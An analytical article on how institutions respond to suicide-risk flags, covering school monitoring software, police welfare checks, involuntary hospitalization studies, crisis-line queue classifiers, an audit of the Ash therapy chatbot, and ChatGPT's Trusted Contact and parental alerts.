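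A call to the family does harm when the family is part of the problem, or when the call reveals private information beyond the danger itself. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, partly because of that risk. In Vancouver, at least six students may have been outed to school staff in the same way. Meta's notices to parents about teenagers' searches carry a similar risk on a larger scale. Scripps News' *Meta now alerts parents when teens search for self-harm content* (2026) reports that the notices now cover Facebook and Meta AI as well as Instagram.

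These cases show that calls to families can go badly, but not how often. The April report from Safe2Tell (2026), Colorado's tip line for concerns about students, lists 1,215 cases in which someone notified the parents. The tips come from people, not software, and the report does not give the results of notifying them. Staff can lower the risk by telling parents about the danger without showing them the student's writing.

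### A police welfare check

In a welfare check, police officers visit someone to see whether they are safe. According to Bryan and Lurye, Gaggle calls school officials when a student seems to be in imminent danger and may contact the police in the rare cases when nobody answers. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that school districts in Missouri often rely on local police to follow up on after-hours alerts. A message that would lead to a talk with a counselor at 2 p.m. might therefore lead to a welfare check at 11 p.m., even though the danger is no greater.

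Police officers who arrive unannounced can frighten someone who is already distressed, and they usually know little about the person. LAist reports that a ninth grader's mother said police heard about a flag on her son's device before she did, and that they questioned him at length. A police check can also lead to hospitalization. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officers can take someone to be evaluated for involuntary hospitalization without first asking a county official, and police initiated 22.5% of the evaluations in a study described below.

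Surveys give some idea of how often police get involved. *Hidden Harms* (2022), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, found that 44% of teachers at schools with monitoring software knew of students whom police had contacted because of it. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025), the group's later survey, found that police involvement had fallen since 2022. Safe2Tell's April report lists more welfare checks (360) than tips about suicide (295), so some checks must have followed other kinds of tip.

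These figures don't include how many checks found someone in danger or how many made matters worse. If someone is about to attempt suicide and nobody else can reach them, a welfare check may be the only response fast enough. Sending police is far less justified when a counselor could phone the person.

### Involuntary hospitalization

*Beyond risk*, a 2025 article, cites a meta-analysis that put the suicide rate in the first three months after leaving a psychiatric hospital at about 100 times the global average. For patients admitted because of suicidal thoughts or attempts, it was about 200 times the average. These figures do not show that hospitals cause suicides, because hospitals admit people who are already in danger.

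A randomized trial could separate the effect of hospitalization from the danger that led to it, but few doctors would agree to release a patient they thought was about to die. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* discusses these ethical and practical obstacles and calls for health systems to collect data more systematically. Meanwhile, researchers have looked for situations where hospitalization already depends on chance.

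*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studies involuntary hospitalization in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Pennsylvania law lets an emergency doctor have someone held for up to five days if mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others. Doctors there generally take the most urgent case waiting, so which doctor a patient sees is largely chance. Doctors near the lenient end of the range hospitalized 64% of the people they evaluated, while those near the strict end hospitalized 93%.

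The study covers 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 between June 2014 and the end of 2023. If strict and lenient doctors see similar patients, any difference in how the patients fare should come from the additional hospitalizations:

effect of hospitalization = difference in outcome rates ÷ difference in hospitalization rates.

Suppose strict doctors hospitalize 90% of patients and lenient doctors 70%, and the death rate is 0.2 percentage points higher among the strict doctors' patients. Dividing that difference by the 0.20 difference in hospitalization rates gives an estimated increase in the risk of death of one percentage point per additional hospitalization. The estimate applies only to borderline patients, whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would release. They made up about 43% of the sample.

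Without hospitalization, an estimated 1.1% of the borderline patients would have died by suicide or overdose within three months. Hospitalization raised that share by 1.0 percentage point, or about one more death for every 100 patients. It also raised the share charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%.

Lost work and housing may be part of the reason hospitalization appeared to raise patients' risk of death. Earnings fell by about 19% in the quarter after the evaluation. In the month after the evaluation, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points among people who had not used a shelter in the past year. But lost pay cannot be the whole explanation, because patients held for five days or less had no clear drop in earnings and hospitalization still appeared to raise their risk. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a 2026 review, lists other ways a hospital stay might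 cause harm, including trauma, stigma and separation from friends and family.

Freddie deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, doubts that patients were assigned to doctors at random, or that the doctors affected them only through the decision to hospitalize. Emanuel and colleagues can largely answer the first objection, since patients' recorded characteristics did not predict how strict their doctor was. They acknowledge that no test can settle the second. A lenient doctor might, for instance, do more to arrange outpatient care, which would make release look safer than it would be with another doctor.

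The result is also hard to apply to suicide alone. The deaths include accidental overdoses, and only about half of the people evaluated had reportedly attempted suicide. Others were evaluated because someone thought they might hurt another person or could not look after themselves. The county hospitalizes 78% of those it evaluates, so its borderline patients may be less ill than borderline patients elsewhere. Pim Welle, one of the researchers, told MindSite News (*In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good*, 2025) that abolishing the system because of their work would be a "tragic conclusion", but Welle does think the county should hospitalize fewer borderline patients.

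The team also tried to measure the effect of being brought in for an evaluation. When a relative or friend requests one, a county official decides by phone whether to approve it, and officials' approval rates range from 73% to 95%. If the official approves, police take the person to the emergency department. People whose cases went to the more approving officials did not have clearly worse outcomes, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out serious harm. This may be the closest thing to a test of police pickups, but it can't separate their effect from that of the evaluation and hospital stay that usually follow.

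### Who benefits from admission

Ross, Bossarte and colleagues (2024), in *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors*, asked which patients hospitalization helps. They used records of 196,610 visits that US veterans made to emergency or urgent care between 2010 and 2015, after suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. Doctors hospitalized the patient in 71.5% of these visits.

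The researchers used health records and information about where patients lived to adjust for differences between patients who were hospitalized and those who were not. They divided patients by diagnosis and by how recently the patients had attempted suicide. They then built their models on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest.

| | Allegheny County study | Veterans study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults evaluated for involuntary hospitalization | Veterans with suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt |
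| Outcome | Death by suicide or overdose | Suicide attempt, fatal or not |
| Follow-up | 3 months | 12 months |
| Estimated risk if released | 1.1% (borderline patients) | 12.0% |
| Estimated risk if hospitalized | 2.1% (borderline patients) | 11.9% |

Individual results varied widely around the veterans' average. Among patients who had attempted suicide in the past day, hospitalization was associated with a risk 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points lower, depending on the diagnosis. For most patients with suicidal thoughts alone, or an attempt two to seven days earlier, hospitalization made no clear difference. Overall, in the models, hospitalization was associated with a lower risk for 28.1% of patients and a higher risk for 24.0%.

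Ross and colleagues estimate that using these predictions to choose which patients to hospitalize could reduce suicide attempts by 16%, or roughly 19 per 1,000 visits. Hospitalizations could fall by 13%, with about 62% of patients still hospitalized. Nobody has tested this in practice. The 24.0% figure may also be too high, because doctors hospitalize the patients who worry them most, often for reasons they don't record. The Pittsburgh study is less vulnerable to this bias.

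Both studies suggest that hospitalizing more people would not necessarily prevent more suicides. Their results are harder to reconcile for people who have just attempted suicide. The veterans' data suggest that hospitalization greatly benefits them, but in Pittsburgh it was harmful for borderline patients as a group, about half of whom had reportedly attempted suicide. Perhaps those attempts were less recent or less serious. The veterans' study also did not separate involuntary stays, which may be more harmful, from voluntary ones. In research that Emanuel and colleagues cite, patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later.

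The veterans' results separate two kinds of patient that a yes-or-no label would combine. Hospitalization may greatly benefit someone who attempted suicide earlier the same day, but would probably help someone flagged for suicidal thoughts less. A forecast from health records alone can't show the clinician which kind of patient has been flagged.

### Software that watches students

Schools are the clearest example of how one flag can lead to any of these responses. In *Out of Step*, 88% of US teachers of grades 6 to 12 said their school monitored students' online activity, but only 45% of parents knew that their child's school did. Gaggle, one monitoring company, covers about six million students. Its algorithm scans for signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence and sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem may be serious.

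The figures below come from Bryan and Lurye and from a later AP investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025).

| School district | Period | Volume | What the records or staff reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | Over 1,200 alerts | Almost two thirds were nonissues |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Nearly 1,000 alerts | 281 concerned suicide |
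| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | About 10% of all students |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 alerts | 72 led to involuntary examinations |

The Lawrence alerts included more than 200 false alarms over homework. If Gaggle followed its usual procedure, its reviewers approved most of these alerts before the school saw them. A reviewer who sees only a screenshot may not know that the class is writing about mental health. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Ten companies said they used AI to flag students, but only six said they had a team of human reviewers.

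In Polk County, 72 of 500 alerts over four years, about one in seven, led to an examination under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation against a person's will. That is a high share for such a forceful response. The district has over 100,000 students, so 500 alerts is very few compared with Vancouver, and the count may include only alerts serious enough to reach the school safety program. These counts don't show how many of the 72 cases involved a child in real danger. The Pittsburgh study excluded anyone under 18, so it cannot show whether the examinations helped these children.

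The same software also looks for threats, and those alerts can lead to arrest. In Tennessee in 2023, friends teased a 13-year-old girl about her complexion, and she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in jail. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had misused the product and should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". But state law required schools to report threats of mass violence to police, so the school had little discretion to handle it that way.

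School staff also describe students whom the alerts helped. In a district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages on a monitored account because the student knew staff would read them. A counselor quoted in Route Fifty's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* (2024) got a call about an elementary school pupil who had searched "how to die". The child was only curious, but the counselor was glad of other alerts from the same program, GoGuardian Beacon. Officials in Lawrence credit Gaggle with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, though these were a small share of the alerts even if all of them were real.

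Such accounts can't show how many of these students would have found help anyway. A 2023 report from RAND, a research organization, found little evidence of either benefits or risks. According to K-12 Dive, the report advised districts to track what happens to students after an alert. Few districts seem to publish such figures, and companies rarely disclose their false-alarm rates. In Lawrence, students sued over the monitoring. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of monitoring. A federal judge later found that the district had broken the state's open records law by not answering students' requests about the switch, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*.

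The most favorable evidence comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint that compares 65 US counties where schools used Beacon with 1,236 control counties. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for region and population.

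But counties were not assigned to Beacon at random, and those that bought it may also have hired counselors or started other prevention programs. Youth suicides are rare, so rates in 65 counties can change a good deal by chance. GoGuardian (2025) writes "we analyzed" when describing the study, which suggests that the company took part in it. A trial that introduced the software first in randomly chosen schools, and offered the same counseling in every school, would give much better evidence.

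Vancouver's contract costs $328,036 for three years, which Bryan and Lurye compare to the price of one more counselor. If staff in Lawrence spent 15 minutes on each of roughly 800 nonissues, they lost about 200 hours that they could have spent with students who needed to talk.

### Whether people stop talking

Monitoring can also do harm if people who expect a forceful response stop saying how they feel. In *Hidden Harms*, about half of students said they were not comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew someone was monitoring them. A student in Owasso told Bryan and Lurye that after learning about Gaggle she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. The Vancouver counselor thought Gaggle was good at catching self-harm but said students find ways around it once they know about it.

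The survey is decent evidence that monitoring changes what students write, but weaker evidence that it stops them from getting help, because the question was about thoughts and feelings in general. A student who no longer writes about suicide on a school laptop may tell a friend instead, or tell no one. Researchers could find out by surveying students anonymously before and after schools adopt the software and asking those with suicidal thoughts whether they had told anybody.

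Callers to crisis lines face a similar choice. Counselors at 988, the US crisis line, can send emergency services without the caller's agreement if they believe the caller is in imminent danger and cannot find another way to keep them safe. Trans Lifeline, a support line run by transgender people, promises not to do this, because some of its callers fear the police. There is little good evidence on how many people avoid crisis lines because they fear an unrequested visit, or on how callers feel after one.

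If many people stay away, the loss could be serious. AJMC (2026) describes an analysis that linked 988 to fewer youth suicides, and notes earlier evidence that callers' suicidal thoughts often ease right away. States where more people use the line may also have had other prevention programs, so 988 may not explain the whole reduction. On the other hand, if a crisis line never sent help without consent, some callers would die who might later have been glad that someone came.

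The 2005 trial supports a point that defenders of screening often make, that asking about suicide does not make people suicidal. It did not test whether people answer honestly when they expect a "yes" to bring police or a hospital stay. A student can find the question harmless and still say "no" because a friend's honest answer led to an involuntary examination. A direct question from a counselor has one advantage over silent monitoring, because the student knows who is asking and can ask what will happen next.

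### People without a flag

Doing nothing can also cause harm, and flagging some patients may make clinicians more likely to do nothing for the others. A clinician may take the absence of a flag as a sign that the patient is safe, although an unflagged patient's risk is often not far below average.

A model's benefit could disappear if clinicians stop asking unflagged patients about suicide. Suppose 100 of a clinic's patients will attempt suicide, and clinicians ask 20% of all patients about suicide, whatever their risk, so they reach 20 of the 100. The clinic then adopts a model that flags 50 of the 100, and clinicians ask 40% of flagged patients, so they reach 20 of those 50. If they still ask 20% of unflagged patients, they reach another 10, for a total of 30. If they stop asking unflagged patients, the total is 20, the same as before the model. There is only indirect evidence that clinicians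 stop asking unflagged patients, such as the drop in assessments at Vanderbilt among patients who had only an icon.

Unflagged people can also lose access to care. If a service with 40 appointments gives all of them to flagged patients, an unflagged person who asks for help may have to wait, even if they would benefit more. A patient who works up the courage to ask and is told that their score is low may not ask again. Keeping some appointments for people who request them, or whom a clinician is worried about, would reduce this risk. A rule against using a low score to turn patients away would also reduce it.

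### How much force a flag can justify

Staff can apply the threshold equation, which weighs the harm of an unneeded response against the benefit of a needed one, to each response separately. If an unneeded question does one five-hundredth as much harm as a needed one does good, a risk of 0.2% is enough to justify asking. If an unneeded police visit does a quarter as much harm as a needed one does good, the risk must be at least 20% to justify the visit. A flag from the hypothetical model with a PPV of 9% could therefore justify the question but not the visit.

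A clinician considering a hospital stay has to judge both how much danger the patient is in and whether the stay would reduce it. If the stay would not reduce the danger, it is not worthwhile as a way to prevent suicide, however high the patient's risk score.

| Response | What staff should know first |
|---|---|
| Private question or helpline number | The flag is enough |
| Call to family | Someone has read the message in context, and the family is not an obvious source of danger |
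| Police welfare check | There are signs of danger within hours, and nobody better placed can reach the person |
| Involuntary hospitalization | A clinician has examined the person, found immediate danger, and judged that a stay would help and that nothing milder would keep them safe |

Staff can usually learn whether a stronger response is needed by trying a milder one first. By talking to the person, they may learn that the person plans to attempt suicide that night, or that the flagged sentence came from a song. Waiting for certainty can also cause harm, so if a message suggests that an attempt is under way, staff should send help without trying milder responses first.

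A 16-year-old might write in a school document at 10:40 on a Tuesday night, "I'm tired of pretending. I don't want to be here anymore." Further down, she mentions a girlfriend her parents don't know about. If the response goes badly, a reviewer sees only the flagged sentence, gets no answer from the school and calls the police. Two officers wake her parents and show them the whole document. She refuses to speak, the officers take her silence as a sign of danger, and a doctor who has never met her has her held for three days. The district counts the alert as a success, but she stops writing on the school laptop when she comes home.

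In the good version, the reviewer reads the whole document, finds no plan, goodbye or deadline, and reaches the on-call counselor. The counselor knows the girl and calls her that night to ask directly whether she is thinking about suicide. The girl says that for several weeks she has wished she were dead, but she has no plan and feels safe until morning. The next day, she and the counselor write a safety plan and together tell her mother about the suicidal thoughts, without mentioning the girlfriend. The counselor arranges to see her again Friday. If the girl had written that she would be dead by morning, and neither the counselor nor her parents could reach her, the counselor should have sent emergency help at once.

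## How do chat services and chatbots put people behind the classifier?

Services with staff on duty can have a person look at every flag within minutes, but most chatbot responses to a flag are automatic. A person reviews a conversation only before the company notifies a parent or friend, or months later, when auditors read a sample of old conversations. The main reason is volume. One telehealth company's crisis team had about 25 flagged messages a day to read, whereas more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT.

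### A crisis team with a Slack channel

Cerebral, a US online mental health company, lets patients message their care team about appointments and medication. Some patients use the same chat to say they are in danger, and these messages used to wait among thousands of routine ones. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes Crisis Message Detector-1 (CMD-1), the software Cerebral used in 2022 to find these crisis messages.

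CMD-1 predates the use of large language models for this work. It first discarded any message that contained none of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages. A logistic regression then scored the rest by the phrases they contained. The people who labeled the training messages marked any that might indicate suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury, including ambiguous ones, so a flag meant only that a specialist should read the message.

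To set the threshold, the developers asked each of six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many harmless messages they would read to avoid missing one real crisis. After a discussion, the group settled on 20. In a well-calibrated model, that ratio gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or 4.8%. But crises made up 32% of the training messages and only about 0.5% of real-world messages, so the model's scores were not true probabilities. The team instead looked for the score that gave the lowest error total, counting each miss as 20 false alarms.

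Swaminathan and colleagues give that score as 1%, and they also report a median score of 1.9% for harmless messages in live use. If both figures were right, CMD-1 would have flagged more than half of the harmless messages it scored, but it flagged only 3%.

Every ten minutes, the software posted newly flagged messages to a channel in Slack, a workplace chat program. Each post showed the message, the time it was sent and a link to the patient's record. A crisis specialist read the post, decided what to do and pressed a button to mark the flag as appropriate or not. The company could use those answers to retrain the model. Support staff still read the messages CMD-1 did not flag and had to pass on any crisis they found, so a missed message usually meant a slower response rather than none.

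In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages. CMD-1 flagged roughly 780 of them, under 1%, and raised about one false alarm for every two real crises it found. The group had said it would accept far more false alarms than that. Lowering the threshold might have been worthwhile, although a much smaller share of the extra flags would have been real crises.

The reported sensitivity of 97.5% is less certain. It seems to cover only messages that got through the word filter, and the paper puts the number of crises the filter blocked at 28 in one place and four in another. If 28 is right, the whole system caught about 93% of the crises, and if four is right, about 97%. Both figures also assume that support staff noticed every crisis the software missed, because the study counted a message as harmless if neither the software nor the staff noticed a crisis.

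The typical time from a patient's message to a specialist's verdict was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. Specialists took a minute or less of that. Nearly all the rest was spent waiting for the software, which ran every 10 minutes, and then for it to process the messages. Running the software more often would therefore have shortened the wait more than hiring reviewers.

Before CMD-1, responses to chat messages took over nine hours on average. Swaminathan and colleagues compare that average with a later median when they report a reduction of nearly two orders of magnitude. If 80% of the earlier messages had got a reply in 20 minutes and the other 20% had waited 45 hours, the average would have been about nine hours and the median only 20 minutes. The nine-hour average also appears to cover all messages, including requests to move an appointment. Patients in crisis very probably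 got attention sooner after CMD-1, but the size of the improvement is unknown, and the study did not measure whether fewer of them came to harm.

### Changing the order of a queue

Crisis text lines are supposed to connect everyone who writes in with a counselor, so they use classifiers only to decide how soon each person reaches one. The shortage of counselors can be severe. In 2020, the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the forerunner of 988, could respond to only about 30% of incoming chats and 56% of texts, according to figures that Swaminathan and colleagues cite.

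Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes how the service replaced its early word-based model with a group of neural networks trained on conversations that counselors had tagged as involving suicide. The networks scored only a texter's opening messages and moved the most urgent cases to the front of the queue. Counselors handled the rest. The service reported that the model identified 86% of people at severe, imminent risk, and that the service could now reach 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. The second figure can be higher because a texter the model misses may still get a quick answer when the queue is short.

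Swaminathan and colleagues report a smaller improvement, with the median wait for high-risk texters falling from eight minutes to three and the 75th-percentile wait falling from 35 minutes to 11. If a quarter of these texters still waited more than 11 minutes, 94% cannot have had an answer within five, so the two accounts must cover different periods or define high risk differently.

Reordering the queue does not add counselors, so if conversations take as long as before, the average wait stays the same and each person who moves up makes others wait longer. Suppose a counselor becomes free every two minutes and a suicidal texter is fifth in line, ten minutes from an answer. The model misses this texter and moves four people from further back to the front. The texter is now ninth and will wait 18 minutes, instead of ten without the model.

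This is still worthwhile if the model is right much more often than it is wrong, because a few minutes matter far more to someone in immediate danger than to someone upset about an exam. A service can limit the harm by setting a maximum wait, after which anyone moves to the front regardless of their score. It can also rescore people who send more messages while they wait. Crisis Text Line planned to build a model that could adjust its estimate during a conversation, but had not yet done so when it published these figures.

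### Checking a therapy chatbot afterward

Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI for people seeking mental health support, has two automatic safeguards instead of a queue for a counselor. The model that writes Ash's replies is trained to recognize danger and recommend a crisis line. A separate classifier monitors what the user writes, and when it confirms a risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources.

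*Beyond Simulations* reports how often both safeguards failed. Most of its authors work for Slingshot. The researchers randomly selected 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model then checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. When it found signs that the classifier had missed, two psychologists read the conversation, and a third settled any disagreement.

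| | September | December |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The team raised the flagging threshold for December because September's had produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep reading. The higher threshold probably missed few failures, since none of the 318 conversations flagged by only one or two of the four runs in September turned out to be a failure.

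All three failures involved self-injury without confirmed suicidal thoughts. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation just as the session ended. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline number until two sessions later. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning a crisis line, though it had given one a week earlier. That user later wrote that the conversation had made the urge go away. The audit counted this as a failure because it measured whether Ash gave crisis resources, which is easier to check than whether Ash helped the user.

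*Beyond Simulations* reports a failure rate of three in 800, or 0.38%, but the 800 include 456 conversations in which the classifier had already worked. Ash's own replies failed in three of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, or nearly 4%.

Neither percentage covers conversations that the judge also missed. To estimate how many there were, the team had clinicians read another 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the software had decided. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. When a sample of *n* conversations has no failures, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit for the true failure rate at about 3 ÷ *n*. If the true rate *p* were that high, the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)^*n*, would be about 5%. With 600 conversations, the limit is about 0.5%.

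That limit is much less reassuring than it looks, because only about 1% of the conversations involved any risk. Failures in 0.5% of all conversations could therefore mean failures in half of those involving risk. The same calculation for only the six conversations that involved risk gives an upper limit of 39%. Lowering this limit to 1% would require Ash to handle about 300 such conversations without a failure, and clinicians would have to read around 30,000 random conversations to find them.

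The team also estimates between three and about 5.5 failures in all 20,000 conversations. The higher number applies if the judge detected only 54% of the conversations with real risk, the lowest sensitivity consistent with its score of six out of six. But that number also depends on Ash failing equally often in the conversations the judge misses. Ash may well fail more often in those, because two language models are likely to miss the same subtle hints.

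The audit is more convincing as evidence that Ash needs both safeguards. The random sample suggests that roughly 200 of the 20,000 conversations involved real risk, though anything from about 75 to 430 is plausible. The classifier missed at least 80. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colors that stood for self-harm and different degrees of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but Ash's conversational model interpreted the code and gave crisis resources.

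### Who sees a ChatGPT conversation

ChatGPT also responds to most signs of suicidal thinking automatically, by urging the user to contact a crisis line, emergency services or someone they trust. *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (Axios, September 2025) reported that OpenAI had begun to route some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that followed its safety guidelines more consistently. Neither response requires a human reviewer, but OpenAI's staff become involved when the company may tell someone else about the user.

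For adults, that happens through Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to introduce in May 2026. It works like this:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings. The minimum age for the contact is 18, or 19 in South Korea.
2. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it. Nothing is active until they do. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.
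3. If automated monitoring finds signs of a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that the company may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. Trained reviewers check the case, aiming to finish in under an hour.
5. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short email, text message or app notification without any of the chat. It says in general terms that self-harm came up, asks the contact to check in and links to advice on how to do so.

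Asking for consent in advance avoids some of the harm that alerts to families can do, since a user with a hostile parent can name a friend instead. Warning the user in step 3 lets them tell the friend in their own words. The warning could also lead someone set on dying to remove the contact, and OpenAI does not say whether a notice already under review would still go out.

Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy, but a contact who reads only that self-harm came up cannot tell whether to phone tomorrow or drive over now. The notice could state how urgent the reviewers thought the situation was without revealing what the user wrote. Scores from OpenAI's moderation tool would be a poor substitute for the reviewers' judgment, because the tool scores many less severe posts at the highest level.

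OpenAI introduced alerts to parents earlier, in September 2025. *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* (Jackson, 2025) describes a similar sequence of automated detection followed by review by trained staff.

| | Trusted Contact | Parental notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Adults whose chosen contact has accepted | Teenagers whose account is linked to a parent's |
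| Topics | Self-harm | Suicide, self-harm, violence and, since August 2026, eating disorders |
| Who receives the notice | One adult of the user's choice | The linked parent or guardian |
| What the notice contains | A general reason and a link to advice | The child's name and the general topic |

In July 2026, OpenAI extended the parental alerts to cases where it had deactivated a teenager's account over violent threats. Parents cannot use the controls to read a teenager's chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Teenagers without a linked parent account still get ChatGPT's other protections, but no one receives an alert about them.

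Under OpenAI's 2025 plans for teenagers, the company might also contact the police as a last resort if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress and it could not reach the parents, AINews reported. A resulting welfare check would carry the usual dangers, and the officers would be acting on a conversation with a chatbot. The Trusted Contact announcement describes no such step for adults. ChatGPT encourages them to call emergency services themselves, and if the trusted contact is asleep, there may be nobody else to act.

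### More than a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that this came to about 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimate might change considerably as its methods improved.

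If reviewers spent two minutes on each of those people, they would need 40,000 hours every week, which is the work of 1,000 people on 40-hour weeks with no breaks. Two minutes is also very little time to read a long conversation and decide whether to alarm someone's family.

The real workload would be larger because no classifier finds exactly the right 1.2 million people. A classifier with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find nearly all of them, but it would also flag 1% of everyone else, another eight million people. Only 13% of its flags would be correct, and reading them all would take more than 7,500 staff. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing the problem to screening for a rare disease.

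The number of users has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million a week in February, and by September the company claimed over a billion. If the rate is still 0.15%, that is at least 1.5 million people a week, which would take at least 1,250 reviewers spending two minutes on each person. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer rate, and changes to ChatGPT or its users could have raised or lowered it.

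In its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, published in October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day and that under 2% chat for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The reported figures don't include the number of conversations about self-harm or of alerts to parents. It is also hard to learn much from an average about the few teenagers who rely on ChatGPT during a crisis.

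The report did include one figure on whether a safeguard works. Nearly half of the teenagers reminded to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Many of them might have stopped anyway. To find out, OpenAI would have to withhold the reminder from some teenagers at random and compare how long the two groups kept chatting.

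A small team can still review Trusted Contact cases because most users are not enrolled. If 1% of the 1.2 million had an active contact, about 12,000 cases a week would need review, or roughly 70 an hour. At two minutes each, this would take ten people working full time. The company would need more than ten to meet its one-hour target, since cases arrive at night and in bursts. The other 99% would get only ChatGPT's automatic response.

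Whether someone gets human review depends at least as much on enrollment as on how much danger they are in. People who plan ahead and have a friend to name are covered, but someone who has lost touch with everyone may have nobody to name, and would probably benefit more from a review that led to an offer of professional help.

### A test of the alerts to parents

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested whether parental alerts arrive. Its risk assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, covers the weeks before and after OpenAI launched a new version of ChatGPT for teenagers on August 18, 2026. Adult testers posed as teenagers aged 13 to 17.

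In one experiment, testers created more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent account before sending the first message. They then played four characters in crisis: one who was suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

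Alerts did arrive during a separate test of ChatGPT's replies, in which testers used the same accounts for weeks. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource.

| Accounts | Prompts | Prompts calling for a crisis resource | Alerts | When the alerts arrived |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | Up to an hour of chat each | All conversations included explicit disclosures | 0 | |
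| One 13-year-old's account, before the launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| Another 13-year-old's account, after the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within the hour of testing on that topic |

After the launch, the alerts did not repeat even though the testers continued to write about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The alerts also did not give the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether it had happened ten minutes or two days earlier.

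The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework all year and mentions suicide for the first time may be no better protected than one with a new account.

OpenAI disputes this. When it reviewed a draft, it told the Institute that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. A spokesperson later said that most of the tests had probably ended before the three hours were up, 凤凰网 reports. The Institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation but did not publish how many accounts were in each group.

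If only one or two accounts had been linked for long enough, the lack of alerts would be weak evidence. If six had been, a system that alerted parents to 90% of such conversations would have sent no alerts for all six only about once in a million tries. The experiment would then show a serious fault, but not that account history caused it. The accounts that produced alerts also differed from the new ones in being on paid plans and having been linked for weeks. OpenAI's reviewers may also have read some of the conversations and decided that they did not warrant an alert.

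Researchers could test these explanations against each other by linking 40 new accounts and waiting a full day. For the next few weeks, they would use half the accounts for ordinary homework questions and the other half for sensitive conversations, then make the same explicit disclosure on all 40. A difference in how often the two halves triggered alerts would support the Institute's theory, while equal rates would make OpenAI's explanation more plausible.

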